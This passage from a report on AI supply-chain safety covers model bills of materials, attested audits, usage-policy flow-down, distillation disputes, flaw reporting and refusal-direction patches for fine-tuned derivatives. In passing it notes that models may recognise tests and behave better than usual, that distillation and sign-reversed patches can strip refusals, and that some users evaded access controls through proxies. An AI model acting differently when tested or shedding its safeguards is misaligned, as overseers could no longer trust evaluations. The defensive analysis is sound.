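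The scheme assumes that the data suppliers and signing authorities are honest, and Safronov and colleagues stress that "trusted" doesn't necessarily mean "secure". They compare TAIBOM's features with those of SPDX, CycloneDX and model cards, but don't report a trial in a real supply chain. They also leave revocation to future work. If A discovers that T was badly flawed, A's old statement still has a valid signature and B's bill still links to it. A could reduce the problem by giving the claim itself an expiry date, as in the invented contract between A and B.

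An Internet-Draft by Sharif would extend the chain of attestations so that it runs from the training data through fine-tuning and quantization to each answer the model gives. The draft is an individual's proposal, not an adopted standard.

### Proving that a test took place

So far E has had to take A's word that A ran T. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the test inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a server that even the server's owner can't read or alter. The model's developer and the auditor each check that the environment is genuine. The developer then sends it the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and prompts. The environment runs the test and releases a single overall result. The hardware signs a statement that ties this result to the hashes of the model, the code and the prompts, and the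 statement goes into a public log.

A could test B's model without revealing its prompts to B, B wouldn't have to hand over its weights, and E could confirm that the result belonged to K. If B also ran the assistant in such an environment, E could verify that the answers came from the tested model.

The prototype was slow and expensive. Running a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on a similar processor without the protection and $0.12 on a graphics processor. The prototype was therefore about 48 times as expensive as the graphics processor. (The figure of 21.7 in the paper's introduction compares the unprotected processor with the graphics processor.) Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about five times on graphics processors that support sealed environments.

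B could afford it even at the prototype's prices. The comparison in the previous section needed 2,425 answers from B's model. At 300 tokens each, they would cost about $42 and take four and a half days, compared with about 90 cents and an hour on the graphics processor. The limited memory is a bigger obstacle, because it forced the researchers to test a compressed model. Their protocol can attest that the compressed version came from the full one, and they regard testing the compressed version as a valid approximation of testing the full one. This is doubtful for refusals, which some compression methods weaken considerably. In their toxicity test, the two versions differed little, producing toxic outputs in 2.4% and 2.6% of cases.

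Everyone also has to trust the company that made the hardware, and researchers have found several ways to attack such environments. A zero-knowledge proof is an alternative that doesn't require this trust. It proves mathematically that a model with a given hash produced certain answers, without revealing the weights. But it is orders of magnitude slower, so it is currently impractical for thousands of long answers from a large model.

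Attested evaluation prevents developers from inventing or altering results. A developer could still choose an easy test, or test ten versions of a model and publish only the best result. Attestation also doesn't help if the model recognises the test and behaves better than usual.

### Undeclared parents, merges and distilled models

A bill of materials shows a model's lineage only if the developer declares it. A developer who has removed the parent model's refusals or ignored its licence has a good reason to leave the parent out, and can still sign the false bill of materials. Having to sign may deter some developers, since the signature links them to the omission if it is discovered. But the omission is hard to detect, because fine-tuning can disrupt the traits that would identify the parent.

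The G7's suggestion to list known derivatives doesn't solve this, because the developer can list only the derivatives it knows about and would have to update and re-sign A's bill for each new one. For a popular model, it is more practical for each derivative's developer to name the parent models and for a hub to compile the list of descendants.

Accurate lineage records can be useful even when the people involved don't know each other. Hobbyist C may never have heard of A, but if C's bill of materials gives the hash of B's model and B's gives the hash of M, a reader can trace the blend back to A in two steps. The storytelling model, the blend's other parent, needs the same records, or half of the blend's history is missing. C should also state the merging method and each parent's share, because the same two parents can produce very different models. Signed test results for the parents don't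 cover the blend.

Company D's distilled model is harder to trace. D can declare M as the teacher, and the G7 elements also include how a dataset's maker produced any synthetic data, such as M's answers. But D used A's hosted service and never had M's weights, so it can't compute their hash and has to enter "unknown" unless A publishes it. D can record the version name and the dates it queried M, but these identify M only if A kept the same weights under that name. If D leaves M out, A's service logs may be the only evidence of the link, because the two models share no weights.

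## Usage policies and contract terms passed down to later users

Company D may have had no right to train its phone model on M's answers. Developers of hosted models publish usage policies that list what customers may not do, and OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict training other models on their output. Some developers of open-weight models restrict use in their licences. A developer may cite these terms in a safety case. If A forbids customers to use M to plan a poisoning, it might count the ban as one reason to expect that M won't contribute to one.

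### From a ban to a safety claim

The full argument has four steps, each of which needs its own evidence: A forbids a use, the ban binds everyone who later gets access to M, A detects breaches, and A withdraws access from the people responsible.

| Step | Evidence A would need | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid the use | The terms in force, with any exceptions | Available | Available |
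| Bind later parties | The contract or licence at every link in the chain | A has B's contract, but perhaps not E's | A licence that later uploaders may drop |
| Detect breaches | Tests of how often monitoring catches known violations | Obtainable from logs | None, because A has no logs |
| Withdraw access | How quickly A cuts off offenders, and how many return | Obtainable | None, because A can't recall copies |

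Suppose 1,000 people would like to use M for something A forbids. The ban deters 600 of them. A's monitoring catches and cuts off half of the other 400, and 80% of those never get back in, which stops another 160 and leaves 240 who carry on. If A has published the weights, monitoring and cutoffs stop no one, and 400 carry on. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The 600 are also probably the people who wanted it least, so a ban reduces severe harm by a smaller proportion than it reduces the number of people who misuse M.

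### Terms for hosted models

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit uses such as weapons development and fraud. They also prohibit tools that give tailored advice requiring a professional licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more specific about medicine, stating that a qualified person must review any recommendation about a treatment or dose before a patient receives it, and that the patient must know it came from AI. The current version took effect on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*.

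Under either rule, B couldn't sell its pharmacy assistant as a replacement for a pharmacist. This condition would be valuable, and B and E could show they meet it by keeping records of the reviews. Anthropic exempts general information, such as how a treatment works, so B would need a reliable way to tell general questions from personal ones.

The two companies pass their rules on differently. Under OpenAI's terms, as supplied by the government reseller Carahsoft, the customer "will not, and will not permit End Users to" violate OpenAI's policies. The customer is responsible for all activity under its account, including what people do through its own application. Under such terms, B would be responsible for what Hospital E's staff do through its application, but the clause doesn't specify how B should bind them to the policies. OpenAI's *Service terms* similarly make people who build custom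 versions of ChatGPT responsible for ensuring that those versions comply with the policies.

Anthropic's policy directly covers later users, including customers of cloud providers and authorised resellers, and "the end users of products or services integrating Claude". A nurse who uses such a product may never have seen the policy. If the nurse breaks it, Anthropic can issue a warning or slow, limit, suspend or terminate access. A supplier that sees only B's account may have to suspend B, so every hospital that followed the rules would also lose the assistant.

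A customer's agreed terms can differ from the published usage policy. An older version of OpenAI's reseller terms refers to the policies in effect on the contract's effective date, so a later ban might not apply to customers who signed that version. OpenAI can also grant exceptions to specific partners case by case, and Anthropic can tailor its restrictions for certain government customers. If A relies on its usage policy in a safety case, it should cite the contracts its customers signed and disclose any exceptions.

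### Terms that accompany published weights

Google's restrictive open-weight licence for its Gemma models forbids uses such as sexual chatbots, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). The paper also quotes the licence's flow-down clause, under which anyone who passes the model on must give a copy of the agreement to "all third party recipients of Gemma or Model Derivatives".

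Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) add a list of forbidden uses to terms that otherwise resemble an open-source licence. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) sorted the restrictions into 22 clauses and found that almost all the licences cover discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. The image generator Stable Diffusion made the licences popular. They accounted for 24.0% of the licensed model repositories on Hugging Face in January 2024, and *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) reports that they covered 12.1% of models about a year later. The two studies may have counted differently, so the real decline could be smaller.

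The permissive MIT licence lets people use, modify and sell the work "without limitation", provided they keep the licence text and the copyright notice. If A released M under it, the argument from policy would fail at the first step, because A would have forbidden no use of M.

| Terms | Limits on use | What passes to the next party | Can the supplier cut off access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | The customer must not permit breaches | Yes |
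| Anthropic | Yes | The policy itself applies to end users | Yes |
| Gemma (2025) | Yes | A copy of the agreement | Not to existing copies |
| RAIL | Yes | The original terms, including the use limits | Not to existing copies |
| MIT | None | Licence text and copyright notice | No |

### How often the terms survive

A restriction on use can bind or warn later users only if it is passed on with the model, and it rarely is. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced models from Hugging Face into software on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They examined Python files to confirm that each program loaded the model, then compared the program's licence with the model's. The table shows how often the two licences were of the same type.

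| Model's licence | Applications with the same type |
|---|---|
| Permissive | 91.9% |
| Copyleft (derivatives must use the same or compatible terms) | 25.3% |
| Non-commercial | 6.7% |
| Share-alike (a weaker form of copyleft) | 1.7% |
| AI licence, often with use limits | 0.4% |

Jewitt and colleagues found a licence conflict in 128,568 of the 362,424 model-to-application links they could classify, or 35.5%. In 85% of these conflicts, or 30% of all the links, an application under a permissive licence used a model under an AI licence. The 35.5% is a share of all links, including those from permissively licensed models, which had few terms to lose. When a model's licence did limit its use, those limits were almost always missing from the application's licence.

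The result depends on how strictly one reads an AI licence. A compatibility table that the European Commission uses for ordinary software flagged only 3.2% of the same links, because it doesn't cover limits on use. An application's licence also mainly concerns its own code. A developer can publish a program under the MIT licence and have it download Gemma from the hub, where Google's terms are still displayed. Jewitt and colleagues count this as a conflict unless the application includes those terms. Losing the terms doesn't necessarily lead to misuse, since most people who never see a ban on disinformation don't want to spread any. But A can't argue that later users accepted limits nobody showed them.

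Licences also change between one model and the next. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* compared 320,065 pairs of parent and fine-tuned child on Hugging Face and found a different licence in 14.98% of them. The changes mostly ran from restrictive licences to permissive ones, and Gemma's licence most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT. If each step kept the licence with the same probability, independently of the others, the share of chains that still had the original licence after n steps would be

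R(n) = (1 − 0.1498)ⁿ = 0.8502ⁿ

This gives 72% after two steps, 61% after three and 44% after five. Adding an application at the end of a two-step chain would leave about 47%, using Jewitt and colleagues' figure of 64.5% for links free of conflict.

The steps are probably not independent, because some makers and upload tools copy the parent's licence every time and others never do. In the extreme case, 15% of chains would lose the licence at the first step and the other 85% would still have it after five. An average over all licences can also overstate how long use restrictions last. It includes permissive models, whose makers have little reason to change anything, so a chain that starts from a use-restricted model may lose its terms much faster. Once those terms are lost, every later pair of models with matching permissive licences is still counted as a success.

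Even the mild conditions of permissive licences are rarely passed down. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur et al., 2026) looked for the licence text in 4,077 models labelled as permissive and found that 95.8% didn't include it. Of the applications that used a model with both the text and a copyright notice, only 5.75% preserved the notice. Copying a notice takes little effort and restricts nobody, so if people rarely do it, A shouldn't expect them to copy a page of safety conditions by hand. A machine-readable field in a bill of materials would have a better chance of being passed on.

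Licences sometimes give a platform grounds to act. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed two models related to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, in 2022 and 2023. Its staff publicly explained the decision by citing a section of the underlying project's licence. The case shows that a hub can enforce someone else's terms, but it is little evidence that a hub does so where the danger is greatest.

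### What enforcement figures leave out

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gives unusually specific figures for one kind of breach. It reports that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. A busy legitimate customer could easily produce the average of roughly 670 exchanges per account, so Anthropic presumably had to connect many accounts to see the pattern.

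The count is good evidence that Anthropic monitors its service and can detect large, coordinated breaches, but it doesn't show what share of breaches Anthropic detects. A developer that bans 10,000 accounts might have caught nearly all the offenders or one in a hundred, and a rise in bans could mean better monitoring or more misuse. For its safety case, A would also need to know how much offenders had obtained before losing access, how many came back under another name, and how many innocent customers it cut off.

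A could measure part of this with planted violations. Testers would open 200 accounts that look like ordinary customers' and break the policy in agreed ways, without telling the monitoring team which accounts were theirs. If the team caught 150, A could estimate its detection rate at 75%, with a 95% margin of error of about six points. Real offenders may hide better than the testers, so the rate for them could well be lower. An outside auditor could run the same exercise and publish the rate without revealing the methods.

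Deterrence is harder to measure because logs don't show when someone has chosen to obey a rule. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) describes a possible example. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred the company's researchers from distilling rivals' models years before the United States threatened sanctions, and accepted slower progress as a result. The threats came too late to explain the ban, which may have reflected respect for the rivals' terms, pride, or a wish to build up the company's own expertise.

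### A government customer that refused the limits

Terms can also fail because a powerful customer won't accept them. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. After months of negotiation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a national-security supply chain risk under two laws. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimates its lost business in the billions of dollars.

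The courts have split over the designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The Pentagon remained free to stop buying from Anthropic (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it.

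The dispute is evidence that use limits have practical effects, since the Pentagon would hardly have fought for months over a clause that made no difference to it. But the case also shows that keeping such a limit can hurt a supplier. One that depends on a few large customers might give way in a private contract while leaving its public policy unchanged, and outsiders could not tell from reading the policy.

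The appeals court's majority also took seriously the possibility that an overly constrained model could shut down and cause a military operation to fail. Hospital E has a smaller version of the same problem. A's power to withdraw access supports A's safety case but is a hazard in E's, because the assistant could become unavailable mid-shift. E needs a plan for working without it, and B should ask A to give notice before suspending access over a breach that isn't dangerous.

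### Distillation against the terms

The second test of 2026 directly concerns derivatives. In April, the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American models (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In a memo quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals, White House adviser Michael Kratsios argued that distillers can "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models".

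Three US security agencies followed with a joint advisory on 8 September. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies allege that the companies violated the American developers' terms of use by sending requests through several routes to get around access controls. They also allege that teams of developers shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

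China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to its own technological strength. The commerce ministry said the allegations had no legal basis and described distillation as a neutral technique common among developers everywhere, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The commerce ministry had already claimed in July that many American companies distilled Chinese models (CNA, 2026, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*).

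The ministry is right that distillation is an ordinary technique, and Anthropic itself calls it widely used and legitimate, but using it can still breach a contract that forbids it. Whether American companies breached anything by distilling Chinese models depends on those models' terms, and a licence like MIT would have allowed it. A breach of terms is also a separate matter from a crime, and the advisory's strong language doesn't determine what a court would award.

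The terms have become stricter since the advisory. In October OpenAI announced an expanded ban on using its models or their output to develop competing models. The ban now covers writing training tasks, scoring another model's answers and choosing its training data, even if a different company does the training. Services that give others direct access to OpenAI's models need the company's approval. Anthropic forbids any training on Claude's output without permission, whether or not the result competes with Claude, and also bans unauthorised resale. The wording closes some gaps, but a congressional report described by ASIS found that Chinese users had kept their access through proxies, resellers and overseas intermediaries after American developers tightened their checks.

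Suppose D distilled M in breach of A's terms. No argument based on contracts would cover the resulting model, largely regardless of whether A could win in court. Such an argument, like an assurance contract, supports a conclusion only if the next party meets its conditions, and D didn't. A could close D's account, which would stop further queries but not change the trained model. If D then published the model under a permissive licence, the people who downloaded it would have agreed to D's terms but not A's. They would have no reason to keep A's filter or tell A about a flaw.

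OpenAI warns in its policy that training on its output can transfer capabilities without the safeguards, and gives this as a reason for the ban. It is also a reason not to rely on the ban in a safety case, because models made by people who ignore the ban are the most likely to lack safeguards.

### How much credit a policy deserves

Usage policies have real effects. Companies like B and hospitals like E have lawyers, insurers and reputations, so they will mostly follow a rule they know about. A policy also gives A the right to close a customer's account. Without one, A might breach its contract by cutting off a paying customer. Honest users can also learn from a written ban which uses A never tested or considers unsafe, and they may not be able to work this out themselves.

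Critics who say usage policies are controls in name only have the stronger evidence on published weights, where nearly all applications drop the use limits and nobody monitors the rest. On hosted models, they can cite the 24,000 accounts that Anthropic caught, since the ban hadn't stopped people from opening them.

Much of the disagreement goes away if A's safety case treats careless and malicious users separately. B might sell its assistant without a pharmacist because it never thought about the risk. A clear rule can prevent that, and deserves credit if B can show that it complies. Against someone who wants to poison a relative, the ban deserves almost no credit, and A can claim only the measured effect of its monitoring and account closures. If A has published the weights, it can't claim even that, and has to rely on technical safeguards or on the model's lack of dangerous abilities.

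A can check how heavily its safety case depends on the policy by assuming that everyone who wants to break the rules does so. If its claim about biological weapons still holds, the policy is a useful extra. Otherwise, the claim depends on the people A is most worried about following the rules.

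## Getting flaw reports and fixes to derivatives and deployers

A safety argument that was sound at release can fail later, when someone discovers a flaw in the model. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as any conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of a policy on an AI system's safety, security or other undesirable effects. The policy can be unwritten, and the flaw need not have hurt anyone yet.

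Suppose a researcher tests B's pharmacy assistant and finds that it ignores maximum doses whenever a question is laid out like a veterinary record. B's model got this flaw from M, so A's hosted service has it too, and Hobbyist C's merged model and Company D's phone model may have it. The researcher has heard only of B. A responsibility matrix can assign the follow-up work among A, B and Hospital E, but it doesn't cover C or D.

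| Stage | M on A's servers | M's published weights | A third party's derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Users, testers and A's own logs | Anyone with a copy, but A has no logs | Mostly the derivative's own users |
| Report | Goes to A | Goes to A | Goes to the maker, if the maker gives a contact |
| Triage (judging how urgent it is) | A reproduces the flaw on the live service | A reproduces it on the original file | The maker may lack the skills, and A may not have the file |
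| Finding who is affected | A has a list of customers | A can find only declared derivatives | The maker may not know its users |
| Fix | A changes the model or its filter | A publishes new weights | The maker needs its own fix |
| Notice | A writes to its customers | A makes a public announcement | The maker must see A's notice and pass it on |
| Adoption | Immediate for everyone | Each user decides | The maker decides, then each user |
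| Confirmation | A tests the service again | A can test only its own new file | The maker has to test its own model |

### Where a report goes

Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems from AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. They found five problems:

1. Many AI researchers don't know that the reporting channels exist, or what happens to a report afterwards. Only 3 of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports.
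2. The systems accept different kinds of flaw and classify them differently. Google's programme defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts reports of only three.
3. The forms have between 7 and 53 fields, and many leave out details that developers need. To fix a flaw, a developer has to know the model's version and whether the reporter used the website, the developer interface or another company's product. Most forms ask only for the model's name.
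4. Recipients seldom pass reports on. There is little evidence that developers share them with competitors, even when several models could plausibly have the same weakness.
5. Few systems give guidance on material that is illegal to possess, such as child sexual abuse material, so a reporter could break the law by attaching evidence.

Incomplete forms and a lack of sharing are particularly harmful for derivatives. If the researcher writes only "M" on A's form, A can't tell that the wrong doses came from B's tuned model. A might test M, fix it and close the case without B ever hearing about it.

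In response, Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities and ends there. Otherwise, the answers determine which questions come next. Reporters must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30.

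The reporter can then download the machine-readable report or send it to several recipients at once, choosing from dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. If the report names a particular model, FLARE-AI adds that model's developer and the relevant security teams, coordinators and databases to the list of recipients. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy by default, which reduces the risk that attackers will steal a collection of reports of unfixed flaws.

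This would help the researcher reach A and the big incident databases, but probably not a small company like B, and certainly not C. Longpre and colleagues defer work on flaws that spread through fine-tuning, and haven't yet measured whether their system leads to more reports or faster fixes. The system could be extended to look up a model's declared derivatives in lineage records and notify their makers too.

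Security researchers usually tell a product's maker about a flaw privately and publish it after the maker has a fix. A can likewise warn B and a few other large customers privately. But if A warns the makers of thousands of derivatives, some of them will leak the warning or exploit the flaw, so for a popular open-weight model, notifying everyone is much the same as publishing the flaw.

### Warnings that stay with the original model

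Hugging Face displays security warnings on the pages of models that its scanning partners have flagged. Nguyen and colleagues still found 3,757 of their 16,977 flagged models (22.1%) in the code of at least one GitHub project. The flagged models appeared in 21,313 places in the code of 5,040 projects, and in 1,239 applications deployed on Hugging Face. The 419 fine-tuned derivatives had 22,963 downloads in total.

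These warnings concern unsafe files, hidden backdoors and dangerous operations that run along with a model, not harmful answers. The counts also overstate the immediate danger somewhat, because the most referenced model is one Hugging Face made for software tests, and a program that mentions a model may never load it.

Only four of the 24 derivatives of the text classifier with the unsafe file format had moved to a safe one. Converting the file is one of the easiest fixes, since it needs no new training and doesn't change the weights' values. Many of the makers may not have known about the problem, because the scanners hadn't checked most of the derivatives. This is only one family of models, but if so few makers convert a file, even fewer will probably retrain a model to correct its behaviour.

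Nguyen and colleagues also searched for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files that used flagged models. None of the patterns included a check of the model's hash or origin. Some programs checked a condition before loading a model, but only to select which model to use or to detect a copy already on the computer. In a closer analysis of 289 flagged models, the researchers found 533 places where a program loaded an unsafe file without protection. In 261 of these, the programmer had omitted or switched off a safeguard available in the loading function.

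Programmers who use ordinary software components get more help, because tools check those components against lists of known vulnerabilities and warn about any match. Nguyen and colleagues recommend a similar warning or approval step when a program downloads a flagged model. This would reach people who never look at the model's page, though a derivative would need its own flag or a link to its parent's.

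### Deciding which models a flaw affects

Such tools work because software suppliers publish which versions are vulnerable. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability a number and lists the affected products and versions. A product can contain a vulnerable component without being vulnerable itself, so its supplier can also issue a statement in the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) format that gives the product one of four statuses: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. For example, if a library has a bug in its image-reading code, and B's product includes the library but never reads images, B can declare the product "not affected" and give the reason.

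Nguyen and colleagues propose similar machine-readable records for AI models, which would also describe how models derive from one another. These would work well for unsafe files, because B can check its file's format.

The dosing flaw is much harder to classify because B has no faulty line of code to look for. Suppose the veterinary layout makes M ignore the maximum dose in 40% of attempts and B's model in 6%. Most pharmacists would still call B's model affected. If B tries the layout 100 times and gets no wrong doses, the true rate could still be almost 3%, at 95% confidence. A slightly different layout might also trigger the flaw in B's model more often than the one the researcher found.

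A derivative's similarity to its base doesn't reliably show how much safety and ability it has lost, either. *Safety Direction Adapter* estimates the direction in a model's internal activity that is associated with refusals, and compares this direction between public fine-tuned models and their bases. For derivatives of one small Llama model, the similarity ranged from 0.18 to 1.00, where 1 means identical directions, and was only weakly related to how much safety and ability the models had lost. One Qwen derivative had a similarity close to 1 but had lost 13.8 points on a 100-point scale.

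B's statement should therefore include a test result as well as a status. For example, B could state that the model with hash K ignored the maximum dose in 6 of 100 attempts when tested with the researcher's prompts and without B's filter. A hospital and a hobbyist could then each decide whether 6% is acceptable. As with any known weakness in M, B should treat its model as affected until B has tested it.

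### What EU law has required since September

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of "products with digital elements" to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. For a vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and for a severe incident, within a month.

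The manufacturer files one report through a platform managed by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) confirmed on 14 September that the platform was live. The report normally goes to ENISA and to a national computer security team, which passes it to the teams in other countries where the product is available. The text of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, also requires the manufacturer to inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users.

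How much this helps depends on whether people install the model or use it remotely. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's July guidance, explains that the Act covers software that users download or install, but generally not software that runs remotely. If B sells the assistant for installation on E's computers, B is probably a manufacturer with a duty to report. A's hosted service is probably not a product by itself, although remote processing can count as part of a product if the product's manufacturer designed it or is responsible for it.

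Published weights are a less certain case. A manufacturer's duties don't normally cover free open-source software unless its supplier makes money from it in certain ways, such as using it to monetise other services. But the Act defines such software by its openly shared source code, so it isn't obvious how the definition applies to a file of weights. C gives the merged model away as a hobby and probably has no duty to report anything.

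The nature of the flaw also matters. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, "actively exploited" means there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the vulnerability in a system without its owner's permission. Incidents are events that threaten the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or functions. An attack that makes the assistant reveal patient records would probably qualify. The dosing flaw probably wouldn't qualify if ordinary customers came across it by accident, even if many received a wrong dose. For such flaws, B can rely on the duty to notify in its contract with A, and E needs a similar clause in its contract with B.

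The Act's main obligations start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to exercise due diligence over the components in their products, and report any vulnerability they find in a component to whoever maintains it. This should help A learn of security flaws that its customers discover in M. Orrick also notes that a company that substantially modifies a product becomes its manufacturer, but doesn't have to repeat tests for aspects that the modification didn't affect. It would be difficult to show which aspects of a model fine-tuning didn't affect.

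### Ways to repair a derivative

Suppose A trains M to respect maximum doses in any layout and publishes the result as M2. This doesn't fix B's model, whose weights still come from the old M. B has three options.

| Method | What B needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune M2 from the start | The original training data and settings, and time for a full set of tests | Slow, and C has to wait for B before merging again |
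| Add a patch to the existing weights | A patch made for models with the same base | Can have different side effects on each derivative |
| Filter answers at run time | Control of the software around the model | Leaves the flaw in the weights, and other users can omit the filter |

The simplest patch is the difference between A's two versions. B would add it to its own weights:

W_new = W_B + (W_M2 − W_M)

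This takes minutes and requires none of B's training data. But A designed its repair to work with M's other weights, which B's fine-tuning has changed. The sum is a new model that neither company has tested. D can't use this patch if its phone model has a different architecture from M's.

A filter is the best immediate measure for B. It could compare each dose with a table of maximum doses and block any that are too high. It would also work for D's model. B could then fine-tune M2 while the filter protects customers.

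### A patch for public fine-tuned models

*Safety Direction Adapter* gives the most detailed evidence here on whether one patch can repair many derivatives. The researchers compared eight models in the Llama-3.2-1B family and four fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B with the instruction-tuned model in each family. They used 15 public benchmarks to calculate four scores out of 100, where higher is better: safety (resisting harmful requests), cyber (not assisting with cyberattacks), answering harmless requests, and general ability.

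To make the patch, they ran the instruction-tuned model on harmful and harmless prompts and recorded its internal activity just before it began to answer. Subtracting the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones gives a direction, v, scaled to length 1. In the main version of the patch, each layer has its own v. The patch changes selected weight matrices W in the derivative by

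ΔW = λv(vᵀW)

The term vᵀW picks out the part of the matrix's output that points along v, and the patch enlarges this part by a fraction λ. In the small models λ was 0.2, so the part along v grew by 20% and the rest of the output stayed the same. Finding the directions takes a minute or two on one graphics processor. Anyone can then add the same patch to other derivatives in that family, or remove it, without any training.

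The table shows the average change in each score, with the range across derivatives in brackets.

| Score | Llama: fine-tuning | Llama: patch | Qwen: fine-tuning | Qwen: patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | −4.9 (−17.5 to +6.2) | +8.5 | +0.7 (−13.5 to +18.5) | +3.5 |
| Cyber | −4.8 (−34.5 to +16.2) | +2.9 | −2.3 (−15.8 to +8.2) | +9.0 |
| Harmless requests | +2.6 (−2.0 to +12.6) | −2.1 | −20.1 (−29.7 to −9.0) | −1.9 |
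| General ability | −9.5 (−13.5 to −1.9) | 0.0 | −9.2 (−16.9 to −0.6) | +0.7 |
| Average of the four | −4.2 (−15.5 to +3.7) | +2.3 | −7.7 (−13.8 to −0.9) | +2.8 |

Two models account for most of the average loss in the Llama family. One is the original Llama before instruction tuning, and the other is the derivative probably built from that version. Without them, the average loss falls from 4.2 points to 0.6, and the safety loss from 4.9 to about 1.3. The other six still lost 8.4 points of general ability, but gains on other scores offset most of that in the average. The researchers chose well-documented models rather than a random sample, so these figures don't estimate the typical loss on the hub.

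The patch recovered about 55% of the average loss for Llama and 36% for Qwen, but these figures overstate the repair, especially for Qwen. Fine-tuning had harmed the Qwen models mainly by making them refuse too many harmless requests, and the patch made this slightly worse. Their average rose largely because the patch improved their resistance to cyberattack requests, which fine-tuning had reduced only a little. The patched models scored 69.0 on this measure, compared with 62.3 for the instruction-tuned Qwen.

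The results also varied between derivatives. The average fell by 1.1 to 2.0 points after the patch for three of the eight Llama models. For one of them, using ordinary instructions instead of the harmless prompts to calculate v changed a loss of 1.8 points into a gain of 0.5. An earlier type of patch had much larger effects on Qwen, raising the cyber score by 26.8 points and lowering the score for harmless requests by 21.8.

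The patch did less for larger models. Four derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B gained only 0.6 points on average, about 10% of what they had lost. Four derivatives of Qwen3.5-27B gained 5.6 points on safety and 3.1 on cyber, but lost 7.6 on harmless requests and 2.5 on general ability, so their overall average fell by 0.4.

The side effects depend a good deal on the method, as tests of two others on the small Llama models show. RESTA, which adds a larger weight difference, raised the average by the same 2.3 points. It improved safety less, by 5.9 points, but also raised the score for answering harmless requests by 1.6. SafetyLock, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs, improved safety by 5.8 points but lowered the score for harmless requests by 13.8 and general ability by 6.2. Adjusting a model at run time can therefore reduce its usefulness as much as changing its weights.

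The gains could be smaller in practice, because the researchers calculated v and tested the patch on different prompts from the same benchmarks. They also didn't test the patch against attackers who adapt their requests to the patched model. Someone could weaken refusals by reversing the patch's sign, so the researchers plan a controlled release. They advise testing a model before and after the patch when the stakes are high.

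B would have to do that for its assistant, but this kind of patch would probably not help with the dosing flaw. It makes a model more likely to refuse harmful requests, but a question about a dose is usually harmless, and the assistant should answer it with the correct dose.

### Updates that arrive without notice

A can fix its hosted service for every customer at once, including those who never read its notices. This is the most reliable way to deliver a fix, but A can also replace a model and keep its name without telling anyone. If B runs its product on A's hosted M, B's test results then describe a model that A has replaced.

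Suppose A's fix stops the wrong doses but makes M refuse 6% of ordinary questions about medicines, up from 1%. If B's customers ask 10,000 such questions a day, 500 more will go unanswered. A may consider this acceptable for the sake of safety, and its tests may not include such questions. B might not notice until pharmacists complain.

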